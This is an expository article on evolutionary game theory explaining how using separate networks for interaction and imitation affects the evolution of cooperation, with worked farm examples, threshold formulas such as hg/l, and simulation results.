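# Separate networks for interaction and imitation in evolutionary games, and their effect on cooperation

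## Why a model may need one network for play and another for imitation

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. Biologists use it to study inherited traits, and social scientists use it to study habits and norms that people learn from one another. Much of the work concerns cooperation, because helping others to one's own detriment looks like a losing strategy. Those who accept help and give none do better, so their behaviour should spread.

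In evolutionary games on networks, individuals occupy the nodes, interact only with their neighbours rather than with everyone, and from time to time change strategy. Most models use the same links for playing the game and for spreading strategies, which happens either when individuals imitate their neighbours or when offspring take over a neighbouring place. The mathematics does not require the links to be the same. A farmer may swap labour with the people next door but take ideas about farming from somebody in another valley, and a model of that farmer needs two networks. How much the difference between the networks matters for cooperation depends heavily on the rule by which strategies change.

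### The donation game and the measure of success

The usual test case is the donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give a partner a larger benefit b. A defector does neither. The table shows the payoff to the player named on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

Players face a dilemma because defecting earns c more than cooperating whatever the partner does, yet two cooperators earn b − c each while two defectors earn nothing.

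On a network, each individual uses one strategy towards all its partners and adds up the payoffs. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006), a cooperator with k neighbours, i of whom cooperate, earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. Some later models average over partners instead of summing. Averaging only rescales the payoffs if everyone has the same number of partners, but it can change the outcome if some have many more than others.

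Payoff then feeds into fitness, which determines how readily others copy an individual or how readily it reproduces. The formula is

F = 1 − w + wΠ,

where Π is the summed payoff and w, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the game counts. At w = 0 the game has no influence and strategies drift at random. Most of the formulas in this field belong to weak selection, the limit in which w is very small. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, give two reasons for working there. People take part in many games at once, so any single game adds little to their overall performance. The other reason is practical: weak selection allows analytical results that strong selection does not. The results seem to carry some way beyond the limit. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, ran simulations in which cooperating cost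 2.5 per cent of fitness, a figure that experimenters had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast, and the weak-selection thresholds were still highly accurate.

Without mutation, a finite population eventually consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. The fixation probability is the chance that the lineage of a single mutant, placed at random among N − 1 individuals of the other type, takes over the population. If strategies made no difference, this probability would be 1/N, because one of the N individuals eventually becomes the ancestor of everyone and the mutant is equally likely to be any of them. Selection favours cooperation when a lone cooperator among defectors has a fixation probability greater than 1/N. Some papers instead use the criterion that a lone cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over than a lone defector among cooperators.

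### One step on a ring of six farms

In a simple example, Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eva and Finn own six farms around a lake, in that order, with Finn's land meeting Ada's. Ada, Ben and Cleo lend labour to both neighbours, while the other three lend none. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1, Ben has two cooperating neighbours and earns 6 − 2 = 4, which gives him a fitness of 1.3. Ada and Cleo each have one cooperating neighbour, so they earn 3 − 2 = 1 and have a fitness of 1.0. Dan and Finn each get help from one neighbour and give none, so they earn 3 and have a fitness of 1.2. Eva neither gives nor gets help, so she earns 0 and has a fitness of 0.9.

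An update rule uses these numbers to determine how farmers change strategy. We first assume that farmers copy the same neighbours they play with, and look at the border between Cleo, the last cooperator, and Dan, the first defector.

Under the death-birth rule, a random individual gives up its place and the neighbours compete for it in proportion to fitness. In genetic evolution, this means that the farmer dies and a neighbour's child moves in, while in cultural evolution the farmer adopts a neighbour's strategy. If Dan gives up his place, Cleo and Eva compete for it, and cooperation wins with probability 1.0/1.9, about 53 per cent. If Cleo gives up hers, Ben and Dan compete, and defection wins with probability 1.2/2.5, or 48 per cent, so the border tends to move in the cooperators' favour.

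Under the birth-death rule, one individual first reproduces, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. The six fitnesses add up to 6.6, so Cleo's offspring replaces Dan with probability (1.0/6.6) × ½ and Dan's replaces Cleo with probability (1.2/6.6) × ½. Dan's probability is higher for any b and c, because both receive equal help but only Cleo loses fitness by giving it.

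The imitation rule works like death-birth, except that the farmer can also keep the present strategy. Dan chooses among his own strategy (1.2), Cleo's (1.0) and Eva's (0.9), so he switches to cooperation with probability 1.0/3.1. Cleo chooses among her own strategy (1.0), Ben's (1.3) and Dan's (1.2), so she switches to defection with probability 1.2/3.5.

Under pairwise comparison, a random farmer looks at one random neighbour and is more likely to copy that neighbour the more the neighbour's payoff exceeds the farmer's own. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth (2007) use the formula 1/(1 + exp[(Π_own − Π_other)/K]) for the probability of copying, where a larger K means noisier copying. With K = 10, Dan copies Cleo 45 per cent of the times he looks at her, and Cleo copies Dan 55 per cent of the times she looks at him.

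The next table compares the four rules on the same basis. Its middle columns give the chance of each change in a single step, accounting for the chance of drawing the right farmer. The last column gives the ratio required for cooperation on a very long ring under weak selection.

| Rule | Dan turns cooperator | Cleo turns defector | b/c needed on a long ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 8.8% | 8.0% | above 2 |
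| Birth-death | 7.6% | 9.1% | no ratio suffices |
| Imitation | 5.4% | 5.7% | above 4 |
| Pairwise comparison | 3.8% | 4.6% | no ratio suffices |

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues calculated the thresholds for the first three rules. In *Games on graphs*, Allen and Nowak (2014) proved the result for pairwise comparison on every network that looks the same from each node, provided nobody plays against themselves.

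On a ring of six, the death-birth rule requires b/c above 4 to favour cooperation over the whole path from one cooperator to six, a higher threshold than on a long ring. The ratio of 3 in the example would therefore fail, even though it favours cooperation when three cooperators face three defectors. It fails because of the early and late stages, when the first cooperator bears the cost twice and receives no benefit, and the last defector receives benefits from both neighbours.

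### How clusters produce the rule b/c > k

The ring is a special case of a more general result. For networks on which everybody has k neighbours, the 2006 paper found that under the death-birth rule, with weak selection and a population much larger than k, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k.

Fewer neighbours make cooperation easier because cooperators form clusters. Strategies spread only to neighbouring places, so a cooperator's neighbours are cooperators more often than expected by chance, and members of a cluster help one another.

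How much more often? The authors answered with pair approximation, a method that tracks the strategies of linked pairs and ignores correlations over longer distances. Write q(C|C) for the chance that a given neighbour of a cooperator cooperates, and q(C|D) for the same chance next to a defector. Under weak selection these local frequencies settle much faster than the overall share of cooperators changes, and they settle where

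(k − 1) × [q(C|C) − q(C|D)] = 1.

One interpretation is that, with probability 1/(k − 1), an individual and its neighbour share an ancestor and therefore a strategy. Otherwise, the neighbour is effectively a random member of the population.

When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place between them, each has k − 1 other neighbours. (Whoever held the empty place contributed equally to both, so that payoff cancels.) Among those others, the cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperator than the defector has. This extra neighbour is worth b, but the cooperator also bears the cost of helping all k neighbours, ck. The cooperator is therefore ahead when b − ck is positive, which is the rule. For example, when Cleo and Eva compete for Dan's farm, Cleo's other neighbour, Ben, is a cooperator, while Eva's, Finn, is a defector.

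The same count explains why birth-death updating never helps cooperation. Under that rule, the cooperator and defector competing at the border are neighbours. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, which cancels the advantage. Under the imitation rule the threshold rises to k + 2, because a player being updated can also keep its current strategy, and a defector at the border earns more than a cooperator there.

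The authors checked the death-birth rule with a million simulation runs for each fixation probability, at w = 0.01, in populations of 100 and 500. They used rings, lattices, random networks and scale-free networks, in which a few individuals have very many links. The condition b/c > k came out as necessary but not quite sufficient, and the gap was widest on irregular networks with ten neighbours on average. Part of the gap is a matter of size. As Allen and Nowak report, later mathematicians derived the exact condition for a finite population,

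b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2),

and one of them proved it for every network with equal degrees. For N = 100 it gives about 4.3 when k = 4 but 12.25 when k = 10. When each individual has half the population or more as neighbours, no benefit is large enough.

On irregular networks, k becomes the average number of neighbours, and b/c > k is only a guide. Allen and colleagues found the exact weak-selection condition for any network. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator must earn more, on average, than a random individual two steps away, because neighbours of the same vacancy compete to fill it. They calculated the threshold by tracing ancestry backwards. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the expected times until two lineages meet if they start at the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. The threshold is then t₂/(t₃ − t₁). On a star, where every link runs through a central hub, t₃ equals t₁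 and cooperation cannot win, however high b/c is. Joining two large stars at their hubs lowers the threshold to 5/2. In a sample of 1.3 million random networks, 71 per cent allowed cooperation for some b/c, always at a ratio above the average number of neighbours. Other networks can have a threshold below that average. Many stars with their hubs all linked together need a ratio of only 3/2, with an average of two neighbours.

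### Two networks and their overlap

All this assumes that a farmer's partners and role models are the same people. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, dropped that assumption and placed the same N individuals on two networks. The interaction network, H, determines who plays with whom, and the imitation network, G, determines who can replace whom or, in the cultural reading, who is a role model for whom. (They call G the replacement graph; other papers call it a learning or competition network.) Each individual has h links in H, g links in G, and l links in the overlap, L, which consists of the links that belong to both networks.

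On the lake, H is still the ring, so h = 2. But suppose the farmers don't learn from the same people they work with. Ada, Cleo and Eva compare notes at one market, and Ben, Dan and Finn at another. Three pairs also share a lane and can see each other's fields: Ada and Ben, Cleo and Dan, Eva and Finn. Every farmer then learns from three people, two at the market and one on the lane, so g = 3. Only the one on the lane is also a partner in labour, so l = 1. Dan, for instance, plays with Cleo and Eva but learns from Cleo, Ben and Finn.

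If Dan's place opens again in the death-birth step, everyone's payoff is the same as before because their partners are the same. The candidates to fill it are now Ben (1.3), Cleo (1.0) and Finn (1.2), so cooperation wins with probability 2.3/3.5, or 65.7 per cent. This is higher than the 53 per cent on the plain ring, but two of the three candidates cooperate, so the probability would be 66.7 per cent if payoffs had no effect. The game therefore slightly lowers the chance of cooperation here, whereas on the ring it raised Cleo's chance above the neutral 50 per cent. It does so because Finn, a defector who receives help from Ada, is now a candidate for Dan's place, which he could not have been on the ring. For large random networks with these degrees, the death-birth condition becomes b/c > hg/l, which gives a threshold of 6.

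In *Evolutionary graph theory*, Ohtsuki and colleagues explain the effect by where copies of a strategy cluster. Strategies spread along imitation links, so copies cluster there, while cooperators help their partners along interaction links. A partner linked to an individual only through the interaction network, H, is no more likely than a stranger to share that individual's strategy, so clustering benefits cooperators only along links that belong to both networks.

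### Reasons for separating the networks, and for the usual default

Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco remark that people seldom deal regularly with their role models, and that they often learn about a partner by gossip, through contacts who are rarely the same people they deal with. They see a parallel in animals that groom mostly kin but owe much of their fitness to interactions with non-kin. Lugo and San Miguel (2014), in *Learning and coordinating in a multilayer network*, start from social roles. Parents interact with their children but learn how to be parents from other parents, and the children learn from other children. Teachers and students, or firms and consumers, fit the same pattern. In Lugo and San Miguel's model, each of two populations plays a coordination game only with the other and learns only from its own members, so the two networks share no links.

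These examples are plausible, but they aren't measurements. They show that the gap between the two networks can have different causes. Gossip lets people learn from more people than they play with, whereas roles can mean that people play with one group and learn from an entirely different one, so a model of one case may not behave like a model of the other.

Most studies nevertheless use one network for both play and imitation. Szabó and Fáth state in their review that two graphs describe the connections among players, one for the game and one for learning, but they then limit their analysis to systems in which the two graphs are the same. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) still describes the standard picture as one in which individuals interact along social ties and imitate successful peers, and clusters shield cooperators from defectors.

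Using one network for both play and imitation is appealing in large part because it is simpler. If all nodes in a network have the same degree, a single network needs one number, k, while two networks need three, h, g and l, and pair approximation has to track one kind of linked pair instead of three. One network also describes some populations better. If a plant's seeds land close by, the seedlings interact where they settle, among the plants that shade or shelter them. The same is true of bacteria that divide on a surface and feed on what their neighbours release. A single network is harder to defend for people, who can copy someone they have never met.

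The statement that the two networks should coincide is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that a model with one network describes some population correctly, a factual claim that researchers can check by observing whom its members deal with and whom they copy, or by running laboratory experiments on copying. It may also mean that cooperation does better when partners and role models are the same people, which is a conclusion derived from a model. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco mean the second when they conclude that cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma do best if people copy the people they play with.

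A modeller who merges the two networks because that favours cooperation has assumed part of the answer. Whether or not it helps cooperation, Dan learns from Ben and Finn on the lake, and a model that leaves them out misrepresents how he learns. But finding that real people copy outsiders would not show that cooperation among them must fail. The threshold of 6 applies to the donation game under the death-birth rule with weak selection, on large random networks where everyone has the same number of links, and any of these conditions could change.

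## Random networks with partial overlap

The threshold hg/l comes from two papers that Hisashi Ohtsuki, Jorge Pacheco and Martin Nowak published in 2007. The shorter one, *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, covers only the death-birth rule and applies it to the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. The longer one, *Evolutionary graph theory*, gives the full derivation and adds the birth-death rule, the imitation rule and games with any number of strategies. *Evolutionary games on cycles*, which Ohtsuki and Nowak published in 2006, had already defined separate matrices for who plays with whom and who replaces whom, but it solved only cases in which individuals copy their neighbours on a ring.

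The 2007 model places a large population on random networks in which each individual interacts with h others and learns from g others, with l people belonging to both groups. For example, in a district with hundreds of farms, if each farmer swaps labour with six others and learns from six, and two people are in both groups, then (h, g, l) = (6, 6, 2).

### Who resembles whom

Each farmer in this district has two overlap links, four imitation-only links and four interaction-only links. Whether cooperation can spread depends on how often a cooperator's links of each kind lead to other cooperators.

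An exact calculation would have to track 2^N possible states of the population. Pair approximation again tracks only the overall share of cooperators, x, and the chance that a neighbour cooperates, now calculated separately for each kind of link. As on a single network, these chances settle quickly, so the calculation can treat x as fixed and ignore payoffs for the moment.

Take two farmers, Ada and Ben, who learn from each other. Let r be the probability that copying has made them alike, and suppose that otherwise Ben is effectively a random member of the population. If Ada was the last of the two to change strategy, she copied one of her g role models. With probability 1/g that was Ben, and the two are now alike. With probability (g − 1)/g she copied somebody else, who is two imitation links away from Ben, and over two links the resemblance is only r × r. At equilibrium, therefore,

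r = 1/g + [(g − 1)/g] r².

This equation has two solutions. One is r = 1, which describes a population that has become uniform. The other is r = 1/(g − 1), the single-network expression with g in place of k. It applies to both overlap links and imitation-only links, because strategies spread along both.

Now suppose that Ada and Ben only play together. When Ada changes strategy, she copies a role model who isn't Ben. On a large random network, nothing else connects this role model closely to Ben, so any resemblance between them has to pass through Ada, along one imitation link and one interaction-only link. If r is the resemblance along the imitation link and s is the resemblance along an interaction-only link, then s = r × s. Since r is less than 1, s must be zero, which means that playing together does not make two people alike.

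The chances that a neighbour cooperates are therefore as follows.

| Kind of link | Neighbour of a cooperator | Neighbour of a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap or imitation-only | x + (1 − x)/(g − 1) | x − x/(g − 1) |
| Interaction-only | x | x |

If half the farmers in the district cooperate, on average 60 per cent of a cooperator's role models cooperate, compared with 40 per cent of a defector's. Among partners who are not role models, 50 per cent cooperate, whether the farmer is a cooperator or a defector. These values are the same under the death-birth, birth-death and imitation rules, which without selection differ only in how fast they reach this equilibrium.

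### From resemblance to the threshold

Under the death-birth rule, a cooperator and a defector may both be among the g candidates for a vacant place. The cooperator loses hc in payoff by helping its h partners, while the defector has no such loss. The rest of the difference between their payoffs depends on how many more cooperating partners the cooperator has.

Only overlap links can contribute, and each competitor has l of them. One of these may lead to the vacant place itself, which happens with probability l/g for the cooperator and for the defector, so whatever help the previous holder gave is the same for both on average. That leaves l − l/g, or l(g − 1)/g, overlap links to other people. Along each of them the cooperator is ahead by 1/(g − 1) of a cooperating partner. Multiplying the two gives

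l/g extra cooperating partners,

and the cooperator's average lead in payoff is bl/g − hc. On a single network l equals g, which gives the one extra cooperator found there. In the district of (6, 6, 2) the cooperator has only a third of an extra cooperating partner and still pays for helping six people, so b/3 must exceed 6c.

The expected change in the share of cooperators per generation, meaning N replacements, follows from this lead:

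dx/dt = w × [(g − 2)/(g − 1)] × x(1 − x) × (bl/g − hc).

The two factors after w, multiplied together, give the chance that a random individual cooperates while a given role model of that individual defects, because selection can act only where the two strategies meet. The last factor determines the sign. It is positive when

b/c > hg/l,

whatever the current share of cooperators. This independence from x is a special property of the donation game, in which defecting saves c whether the partner cooperates or not. Game theorists call it equal gains from switching.

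In a finite population chance also matters, and a lone cooperator usually dies out even when selection is on its side. Ohtsuki and colleagues compute the fixation probability with a diffusion equation, which combines the average change in x with the variance around it. For the donation game under the death-birth rule the solution reduces to

fixation probability = (1 − e^(−wA)) / (1 − e^(−NwA)), where A = bl/g − hc.

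The probability that a lone cooperator takes over is above 1/N exactly when A is positive. Take N = 500, w = 0.001 and the networks (5, 3, 2), whose threshold is 7.5. With c = 1 and b = 10, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.0029, compared with 0.0020 for a neutral mutant. With b = 7 the probability is 0.0018. A lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector exactly when b/c is above the same threshold.

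The following table gives the thresholds for the seven combinations that the authors later simulated, with the imitation rule added for comparison.

| h, g, l | Extra cooperating partners, l/g | Death-birth, hg/l | Imitation, h(g + 2)/l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 2 | 1/3 | 18 | 24 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 1/2 | 16 | 24 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 20 |
| 8, 6, 4 | 2/3 | 12 | 16 |
| 6, 8, 4 | 1/2 | 12 | 15 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 2/3 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
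| 3, 5, 2 | 2/5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

The required ratios are high. If everyone has six neighbours on a single network, the benefit of helping must be six times its cost. If four of each person's six role models are people they never interact with, it must be eighteen times the cost.

### The imitation and birth-death rules

Under the imitation rule, the threshold rises to h(g + 2)/l, just as it rises from k to k + 2 on a single network. The learner's own strategy is an additional competitor under this rule, and Ohtsuki and colleagues represent it as a loop that links the learner to itself on the imitation network. This loop, which the interaction network lacks, makes the number of imitation links effectively g + 2.

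The number is 2, although there is only one more competitor, because of how contests between a cooperator and a defector add up. In contests between two role models, the cooperator leads by bl/g − hc, as before. In contests between the learner and a role model with the other strategy, the two competitors are direct neighbours on the imitation network. The cooperator still gains bl/g from its extra cooperating partners, but with probability l/g the two competitors also play together, and the defector then receives b from the cooperator and gives nothing back. The defector's expected gain of bl/g cancels the cooperator's, leaving the cooperator behind by its full cost, hc.

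On average, there are two contests between the learner and a role model for every g contests between role models. Weighting the two kinds of contest in this ratio gives a total of g(bl/g − hc) − 2hc = bl − h(g + 2)c, which is positive when b/c > h(g + 2)/l.

Under the birth-death rule, every contest is of the unfavourable type, because the parent and the individual it replaces are always neighbours on the imitation network. The benefit b drops out of the equation, and the share of cooperators falls at a rate proportional to hc, regardless of how the two networks overlap.

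Allen and Nowak attribute this failure to a cooperator's competitors receiving more help than the cooperator itself. Researchers often give a different explanation, that under the birth-death rule individuals compete with the same neighbours they help. Allen and Nowak call this incomplete, because cooperation also fails when the two sets of neighbours are different. In the count for large random networks, both the advantage of living in a cluster and the help that reaches direct competitors come through overlap links, so reducing the overlap shrinks both by the same amount. With no overlap, both are zero, but cooperators still bear the cost of helping.

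The order of birth and death matters little for cooperation. Cooperation benefits when the first step is random and the second depends on payoffs, because the second step then compares individuals who are two links apart. Ohtsuki and colleagues compare their rules with earlier lattice models by Mayuko Nakamaru and co-workers, in which payoffs affect either reproduction or survival. Death came first in both cases, but cooperation did better when the death was random and payoffs determined who reproduced than when payoffs determined who died and a random neighbour filled the place. Allen and Nowak proved that, on separate networks, the condition for cooperation is the same as under the death-birth rule if a random individual reproduces and payoffs determine which neighbour dies.

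### Swapping partners and role models

The networks (8, 4, 2) and (4, 8, 2) have the same death-birth threshold, 16. In the first, each farmer works with eight people and learns from four, and in the second the numbers are reversed. Doubling a cooperator's partners without increasing the overlap doubles the cooperator's total cost, while doubling the neighbours' role models halves the advantage from clustering. Either change doubles the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs.

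The symmetry is easier to see when the condition is written as b × l/(gh) > c. Allen and Nowak interpret the fraction l/(gh) as a return probability, p(1,1). This is the probability that a random step from any individual on the imitation network, followed by a random step on the interaction network, leads back to that individual. The walk returns only if the first step leads to one of the l overlap neighbours and the second leads straight back. There are l such routes, each with probability 1/g × 1/h. Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the same probability.

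However, only the threshold is symmetric. Selection is stronger when individuals have more partners, because more of each individual's payoff is at stake. At b/c = 20 and c = 1, a cooperator competing for a vacancy leads by 2 in payoff on the networks (8, 4, 2) but by 1 on (4, 8, 2). Under the imitation rule, even the threshold is asymmetric. The learner's own strategy carries less weight when it competes with more role models, so eight role models and four partners (a threshold of 20) favor cooperation more than the reverse (24).

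If the networks share no links, l is zero, clustering brings no benefit, and no ratio of b to c is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Cooperators still form clusters along the imitation network, but they do not help the people in their cluster. The exact condition for finite populations is stricter. For symmetric networks, *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process* (2023) shows that selection never favours cooperation when p(1,1) is below 2/N, which rules out very small overlaps as well as zero overlap. Both results assume weak selection. Under other assumptions, cooperation can persist on a lattice without any overlap.

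Overlap isn't sufficient for cooperation either. Ohtsuki and Nowak solved an extreme case exactly, where individuals copy only their two neighbours on a ring but play with the entire population. Every role model is also a partner, so the overlap is as large as the imitation network allows. Under weak selection, a lone cooperator is still always less likely to take over than a lone defector for all three update rules. The condition is the same as in a well-mixed population, where everybody plays with and copies everybody. The formulas for random networks also approach the well-mixed result if l becomes small relative to h or g.

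Under the death-birth rule, the threshold hg/l can equal the larger of the two degrees but never falls below it, because l cannot exceed h or g. This result is slightly weaker than the shorter paper's conclusion that it is "always harder" for cooperators to evolve when the two networks do not coincide. If farmers have six partners and learn from only three of them, the networks are (6, 3, 3) and the threshold is 6, the same as if they learned from all six. Adding role models who are not partners does make it harder for cooperators to evolve. If farmers learn from all six partners and from six other role models, the networks are (6, 12, 6) and the threshold rises from 6 to 12.

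Under the imitation rule, even reducing the number of role models from six to three makes cooperation harder, raising the threshold from 8 to 10, because the learner's own strategy then competes with fewer others. So the claim that separation never helps cooperation holds under both rules, if the interaction network stays fixed and the comparison is with people whose role models are exactly their interaction partners.

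### The simulations

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the death-birth and imitation thresholds with computer simulations. For each combination of degrees, they built a random connected imitation network in which each individual had g links. They then added h − l interaction-only links per individual, giving each h interaction partners in total. Each run began with one cooperator placed at random among defectors and ended when one strategy had taken over. They generated 3,000 pairs of networks and ran the process 5,000 times on each pair, for a total of 15 million runs for every combination of degrees, population size and cost-to-benefit ratio. The population had 100 or 500 members, and w was 0.1.

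The authors measured the value of c/b at which the share of runs won by cooperators crossed 1/N. In theory, the crossing should be at l/(hg). In the death-birth simulations it was lower, by about 0.018 for N = 100 and about 0.0035 for N = 500, and the gap was nearly the same for all seven combinations of degrees. The authors attribute the gap to population size, since it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The exact correction for symmetric finite networks is about the same size. After shifting all the data by a constant to remove the gap, they report excellent agreement with the theory, including the predicted match between networks with h and g swapped.

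A constant gap in c/b corresponds to a varying gap in b/c. The next table converts the shifted values to b/c for four of the combinations.

| h, g, l | b/c needed in theory | N = 500 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 2 | 18 | 19.2 | 26.6 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 16 | 16.9 | 22.5 |
| 8, 6, 4 | 12 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 8.7 |

According to the papers, b/c has to be slightly larger than the theoretical value in a finite population. This is a fair description for 500 individuals, but for 100 individuals with six partners, six role models and an overlap of two, the required ratio is almost 50% larger than the theoretical value. The correction matters most where the overlap is small relative to the two networks, which is also where cooperation is already hardest to achieve.

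For the imitation rule, the same shifts improve the fit, and the simulations confirm that swapping h and g now changes the threshold. They also show new cases of equal thresholds, such as 24 for both (6, 6, 2) and (8, 4, 2). The agreement for N = 100 is worse than under the death-birth rule, which suggests that the correction for size is different. The birth-death rule was not simulated because it never favours cooperators under weak selection.

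### A replicator equation with altered payoffs

The donation game has two strategies and a very regular structure. To cover other games, the 2007 papers also derive an equation for the limit of an infinitely large population, where chance has no effect.

The usual tool for such populations is the replicator equation. It states that the share of a strategy grows in proportion to the difference between its average payoff and the average payoff in the population. For strategy i with share x_i,

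dx_i/dt = x_i × (average payoff of i − average payoff of all).

This assumes that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody. On two networks that is false, since copies of a strategy cluster along some of the links. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the same equation still applies if one changes the payoffs. Write R for the payoff when both players cooperate, P when both defect, T for a defector facing a cooperator and S for a cooperator facing a defector. A population on two networks then evolves like a well-mixed population that plays this game:

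| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | S + m |
| Defect | T − m | P |

Under the death-birth rule the correction m is

m = l[(g + 1)R + S − T − (g + 1)P] / [g²h − (g + 2)l].

The speed of the process also changes, but not its direction. The networks do not change the payoffs between players with the same strategy. When players with different strategies interact, the networks shift payoff from one strategy to the other, so the average payoff in the population stays the same.

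For the donation game on the networks (5, 3, 2), with c = 1 and b = 10, m is 1.43. A cooperator then earns 9 against a cooperator and 0.43 against a defector, while a defector earns 8.57 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. Cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does, so cooperators take over from any starting share. With b = 7, m is 0.91, which is less than c, and defection remains the better choice. The switch happens where m equals c, and solving for b/c gives hg/l again.

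Ohtsuki and colleagues extend the result to any number of strategies by adding a correction of the same form to each pair of them. If a_ij is the payoff of strategy i against strategy j, the correction under the death-birth rule is

l[(g + 1)a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − (g + 1)a_jj] / [g²h − (g + 2)l].

The imitation and birth-death rules have their own corrections, but l multiplies the whole expression in all three cases. Without overlap, the correction is therefore zero, and the networks don't change the direction of evolution in any game. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma die out without overlap because they need help from the structure of the population, and these networks provide none, just like a well-mixed population.

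### The snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, by contrast, cooperators can do without that help. Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the road costs c, which is less than b. If both shovel, they share the cost. If only one does, that driver bears all of it, but both get home.

| | Partner shovels | Partner stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
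| Shovel | b − c/2 | b − c |
| Stay in the car | b | 0 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. A lone shoveller among drivers who stay in their cars earns b − c from each encounter, while those drivers earn nothing from each other. Cooperators can therefore invade a well-mixed population of defectors, but they cannot take it over. The two strategies coexist, with a share of cooperators equal to 1 − c/(2b − c), which is one half at b/c = 1.5.

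Ohtsuki and colleagues give the condition for a lone cooperator to do better than a neutral mutant under the death-birth rule. With p = l/(gh), it is

b/c > [5/2 − p − p/(2g)] / [2 + p − p/g].

Without overlap, p is zero, and cooperators beat the neutral benchmark if b/c > 5/4. A lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector if b/c > (3 − p)/(2 + 2p), or b/c > 3/2 without overlap. Unlike in the donation game, the two criteria have different thresholds. In the modified replicator equation, the first is met if the share of cooperators at coexistence is above one third, and the second if it is above one half.

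Overlap still helps cooperation. When everybody's four partners are also their four role models, the two thresholds fall to about 1.01 and 1.10. Overlap also raises the share of cooperators at coexistence. With four partners, four role models and b/c = 1.5, the modified equation gives a share of 50 per cent without overlap, 65 per cent when two of the partners are also role models, and 90 per cent when all four are. Any overlap also raises the share under the imitation rule. Under the birth-death rule, overlap raises the share if b/c is above 3/2 and lowers it if b/c is below 3/2.

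The paper adds that cooperators in this game do better with more role models than partners. Because g appears separately in the first condition, swapping h and g now changes the threshold, but only slightly, from 1.187 for the networks (8, 4, 2) to 1.184 for (4, 8, 2). The second criterion depends on the networks only through p, so it favours neither arrangement. The number of people who are both partners and role models has a far larger effect.

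### What the formulas take for granted

The thresholds hold for regular networks, in which everyone has the same number of partners and the same number of role models. The overlap must also be regular, meaning that everyone has the same number of people who fill both roles. In the district of farmers, this excludes cases where one farmer works with nobody he learns from while another works with and learns from the same few neighbours. Allen and colleagues later removed this restriction by extending their exact method to any pair of weighted networks. The imitation network must still be connected, because otherwise no strategy could spread to the whole population, but the interaction network may consist of separate parts.

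The method for random networks requires each individual to have at least three role models. With two, the resemblance 1/(g − 1) between neighbours becomes 1, and the equation gives dx/dt = 0. An imitation network in which everybody has two links is a ring, or several rings, where copies of a strategy form unbroken blocks. The method cannot describe such blocks, so Ohtsuki and Nowak needed a separate, exact calculation for the ring.

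Selection has to be weak and the population much larger than h and g. For games in general, the fixation results also require N times w to be small. The donation game is exempt from this last condition because the cooperator's lead does not change with x, so the thresholds could be tested with w = 0.1 and 500 individuals, where N times w is 50. The replicator equation instead requires a population so large that N times w is far above 1.

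The least secure step is pair approximation. It is exact only on an infinite tree, a network with no closed loops. Large random networks come close to this because short loops are rare in them. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011), a rigorous study of the single-network rules, calls the pair-approximation arguments clever but not rigorous. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, used the same approximation for games with more than two players on a single network. Their simulations agreed with it on random regular networks but differed systematically on other graphs. The 2007 simulations used only random regular networks. They are good evidence that the formulas are right where the approximation should work, but they do not show what happens when a partner's partner is also a role model's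 role model, as is common among people who live close together.

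## Exact results for finite symmetric networks

Pair approximation does not show how population size affects the threshold hg/l, or whether the threshold still holds on networks with many short loops. Allen and Nowak answered both questions for networks with enough symmetry by calculating exactly how alike individuals are at any distance. Under weak selection, population size has a large effect, but short loops do not change the threshold.

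### Networks that look the same from every place

In their model, every link has a weight. On the interaction network, it is the share of an individual's games played with a given partner. On the imitation network, it is the share of an individual's copying that would be of a given role model if payoffs had no influence. Each individual's weights add up to 1 on each network, so payoffs are averages over partners. Every link has the same weight in both directions.

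The networks must have joint transitive symmetry: for any two individuals, some relabelling of the population puts one in the place of the other and leaves both networks unchanged. The same relabelling has to work for both networks, so it is not enough for each to be symmetric separately. The adjacency matrices, which are the tables of link weights, must also commute. This means that an imitation step followed by an interaction step must lead to each place with the same probability as the two steps in the opposite order.

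A hundred farms around a large lake can meet both requirements. Suppose every farmer swaps labour with the nearest three farmers on each side and learns from those three, four and five places away on each side. Everyone then has six partners and six role models, and the two farmers three places away are both, so (h, g, l) = (6, 6, 2). Rotating the whole arrangement moves any farm to the place of any other, and the order of steps makes no difference because distances along the shore add up. The arrangement has many short loops, since, for instance, a farmer's two next-door neighbours also swap labour with each other.

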